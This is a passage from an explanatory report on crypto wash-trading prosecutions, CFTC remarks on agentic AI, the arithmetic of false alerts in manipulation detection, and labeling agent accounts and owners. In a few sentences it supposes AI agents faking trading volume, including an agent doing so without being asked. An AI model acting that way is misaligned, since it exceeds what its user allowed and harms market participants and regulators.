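| CLS Global | Video calls, a written proposal, reports on the trades | Guilty plea; $428,059 in payments and seizures, three years' probation, ban from US crypto markets |
| Gotbit | Spreadsheets of fake volume, the 2019 interview | Guilty plea by the founder, eight months in prison; about $23 million forfeited; firm must cease to operate |
| MyTrade | Conversations, the client dashboard | Guilty plea by the founder |
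| ZM Quant | Video calls, Telegram messages | Charges against the firm and two employees |

The CLS Global result comes from *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* (2025). The Gotbit and MyTrade results come from *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* (2025), from the same prosecutors. Several people who ran the client companies also pleaded guilty.

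The FBI then repeated the method with several more tokens. In March 2026, the IRS announced charges of wire fraud, or conspiracy to commit it, against ten executives and employees of Gotbit, Vortex, Antier and Contrarian (*Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation*). Wire fraud is fraud by electronic communication, whether or not the token involved is legally a security. Singapore had extradited three of the ten. Two Gotbit employees had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced, while the charges against the others remained allegations.

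### How much rested on statistics

The four announcements describe evidence from video calls, chat messages, spreadsheets, sales documents and trades that undercover agents had ordered. None mentions a statistical test, but press releases leave out a lot, and investigators may have used trading data to choose their targets or trace the wallets. Still, most of the proof of intent came from the defendants' own words.

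Gotbit sold its services from 2018 to 2024. Its founder described them publicly in 2019, the year Cong and colleagues collected the trades for their estimates, so public evidence of fake volume existed for years before the charges.

Undercover work catches firms that have to explain their product to strangers. It works much less well against operators that wash trade only for themselves, like those behind the largest Polymarket groups, because they have no customers for an investigator to impersonate. AI agents could make undercover work harder, since a person who can tell an agent to generate volume no longer needs to hire a firm like Gotbit. However, the instruction to the agent would be a written record that investigators could use as evidence.

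The CME Group cases show that trading records can provide more evidence when they include orders and owners. Quy allegedly placed orders and then traded against them, and that pattern is itself evidence of what she knew. The exchange also had less to prove than a criminal prosecutor would, because its rule covers what a trader should have known.

The criminal cases produced records that researchers lack. Gotbit's spreadsheets compared "Created Volume" from wash trades with "Market Volume" from everyone else, and CLS Global's dashboard separated its own volume from outside volume. If prosecutors released these records with the matching trades, researchers would have ground truth that no study of unregulated exchanges has had, and could use it to check the rounding estimate. The counterparty scores would not help with NexFundAI, because CLS Global traded it on Uniswap, where customers trade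 with a pool.

None of these cases involved an AI agent that decided for itself to wash trade, and none concerned a prediction market. NexFundAI had AI in its name, but the defendants' programs were ordinary bots that people built to fake volume.

### What the CFTC has said about AI agents

Regulators have so far discussed AI agents mostly in general terms. In a 2025 speech published by Mondo Visione, CFTC Commissioner Kristin Johnson described agentic AI as systems that make decisions, take actions and adapt to changing inputs. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Warns of Agentic AI Risks*, she listed accountability and the absence of a human in the loop among the risks, and suggested using such systems to detect fraud.

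CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised in October 2026 to take a "grounded" approach to finance run by agents and asked the industry how to address AI in derivatives markets, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported. He has also indicated that new rules may follow for AI in trading and financial advice, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. His staff were already meeting firms that wanted to build AI models into advisory software and exchanges.

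Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reported the same month that the CFTC is also building its own AI to police markets. That could speed up the review of alerts, but the rules would still have to establish who is responsible when an agent fakes activity without being asked to.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 accounts, and 100 of them (1%) are wash trading. The test catches 95 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 honest accounts, producing 99 false alerts. Of the 194 total alerts, 95 (49%) are correct.

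In general, if g is the share of accounts that are guilty, s the share of guilty accounts that the test catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are right = g × s ÷ [g × s + (1 − g) × f].

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 15% | 95 | 1,485 | 6% |

The test catches the same share of wash traders in every row, but staff with limited time may examine fewer of them when the false-positive rate is higher. If staff can review 194 alerts and choose them at random, they will examine all 95 guilty accounts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 31 at 5%.

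Honest AI agents could raise the false-positive rate because they quote, cancel and trade in ways that a test may have learned to associate with manipulation. The last row uses the rate at which TradeGauntlet's detector flagged one busy but honest market maker. If such accounts had a false-positive rate of 15% and all other honest accounts had a rate of 1%, the overall rate would reach 5% once busy accounts made up about 29% of honest accounts.

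Growth in the number of honest accounts can also make alerts less reliable. If agents double the number of honest accounts while the number of wash traders stays at 100 and the false-positive rate stays at 1%, the share of correct alerts falls from 49% to 32%. The number of false alerts also grows. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts each day would produce 1,500 false alerts.

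A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alerts correct but misses more wash traders. Suppose it brings the false-positive rate back from 5% to 1% but catches only 60 of the 100 wash traders. The share of correct alerts rises to 38%, but 40 wash traders go undetected instead of 5.

False positives matter most where cheating is rare. If 14% of accounts were guilty, the share of Polymarket wallets with mostly suspect volume, 76% of alerts would be correct even at a false-positive rate of 5%. A crude test can therefore find many fakes in a heavily faked market. A well-supervised market, where cheating is rarer, needs a much better test or other evidence to sort its alerts.

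### Identifying agents and their owners

Supervised markets have long included automated traders. Liz Martin, the head of Coinbase Institutional, told Ang that algorithmic traders have always used machine learning and that agents are the next step. Regulators and exchanges that monitor professional firms therefore can't treat speed or regularity as suspicious in itself. Small customers' accounts are now starting to behave like professional ones, so thresholds set for people will flag more of these accounts.

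A simple remedy is to label the accounts that belong to agents, which Robinhood's dedicated accounts already make possible. An exchange could then compare agents with each other and set a separate threshold for them. It would need to verify the labels, because a wash trader would otherwise claim to be in whichever group had the looser threshold.

Ownership records would help more. If the test behind the 590 alerts, with its false-positive rate of 5%, looks for accounts that trade mostly with one another, ownership records could clear false alerts by showing that the accounts have different owners. If this removed nine tenths of the false alerts and none of the correct ones, about 145 alerts would remain, and 66% of them would be correct. Fast or repetitive trading by the agents wouldn't affect this second check, because it doesn't depend on their behavior.

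That figure depends on the recorded owner being the real one. A wash trader who puts accounts in the names of relatives or shell companies would appear among the cleared cases, and so would two separate owners who agreed to fake volume together. The records would also have to be shared across borders. CLS Global, for example, was a company in the United Arab Emirates with no employees in the United States.

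CME Group's operator ID identifies a person or a team, so if one team runs fifty agents under a single ID, the order record may not show which agent sent an order. The record would be more useful if it also included the agent's name and model version. Investigators could use the name to find the right log. A shared model version could explain why hundreds of agents belonging to unrelated people bought the same coin within an hour, as happened in the meme-coin experiment, without suggesting that one person controlled them.

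To show intent, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of whether a person approved the trade. These can reveal a customer's strategy and finances, so a broker could keep them and hand them over only when a regulator asks about a particular alert. The broker would have to keep them for more than a year, because with a delay like the one in the Quy case, a log deleted after a year would be gone before the exchange brought a charge.
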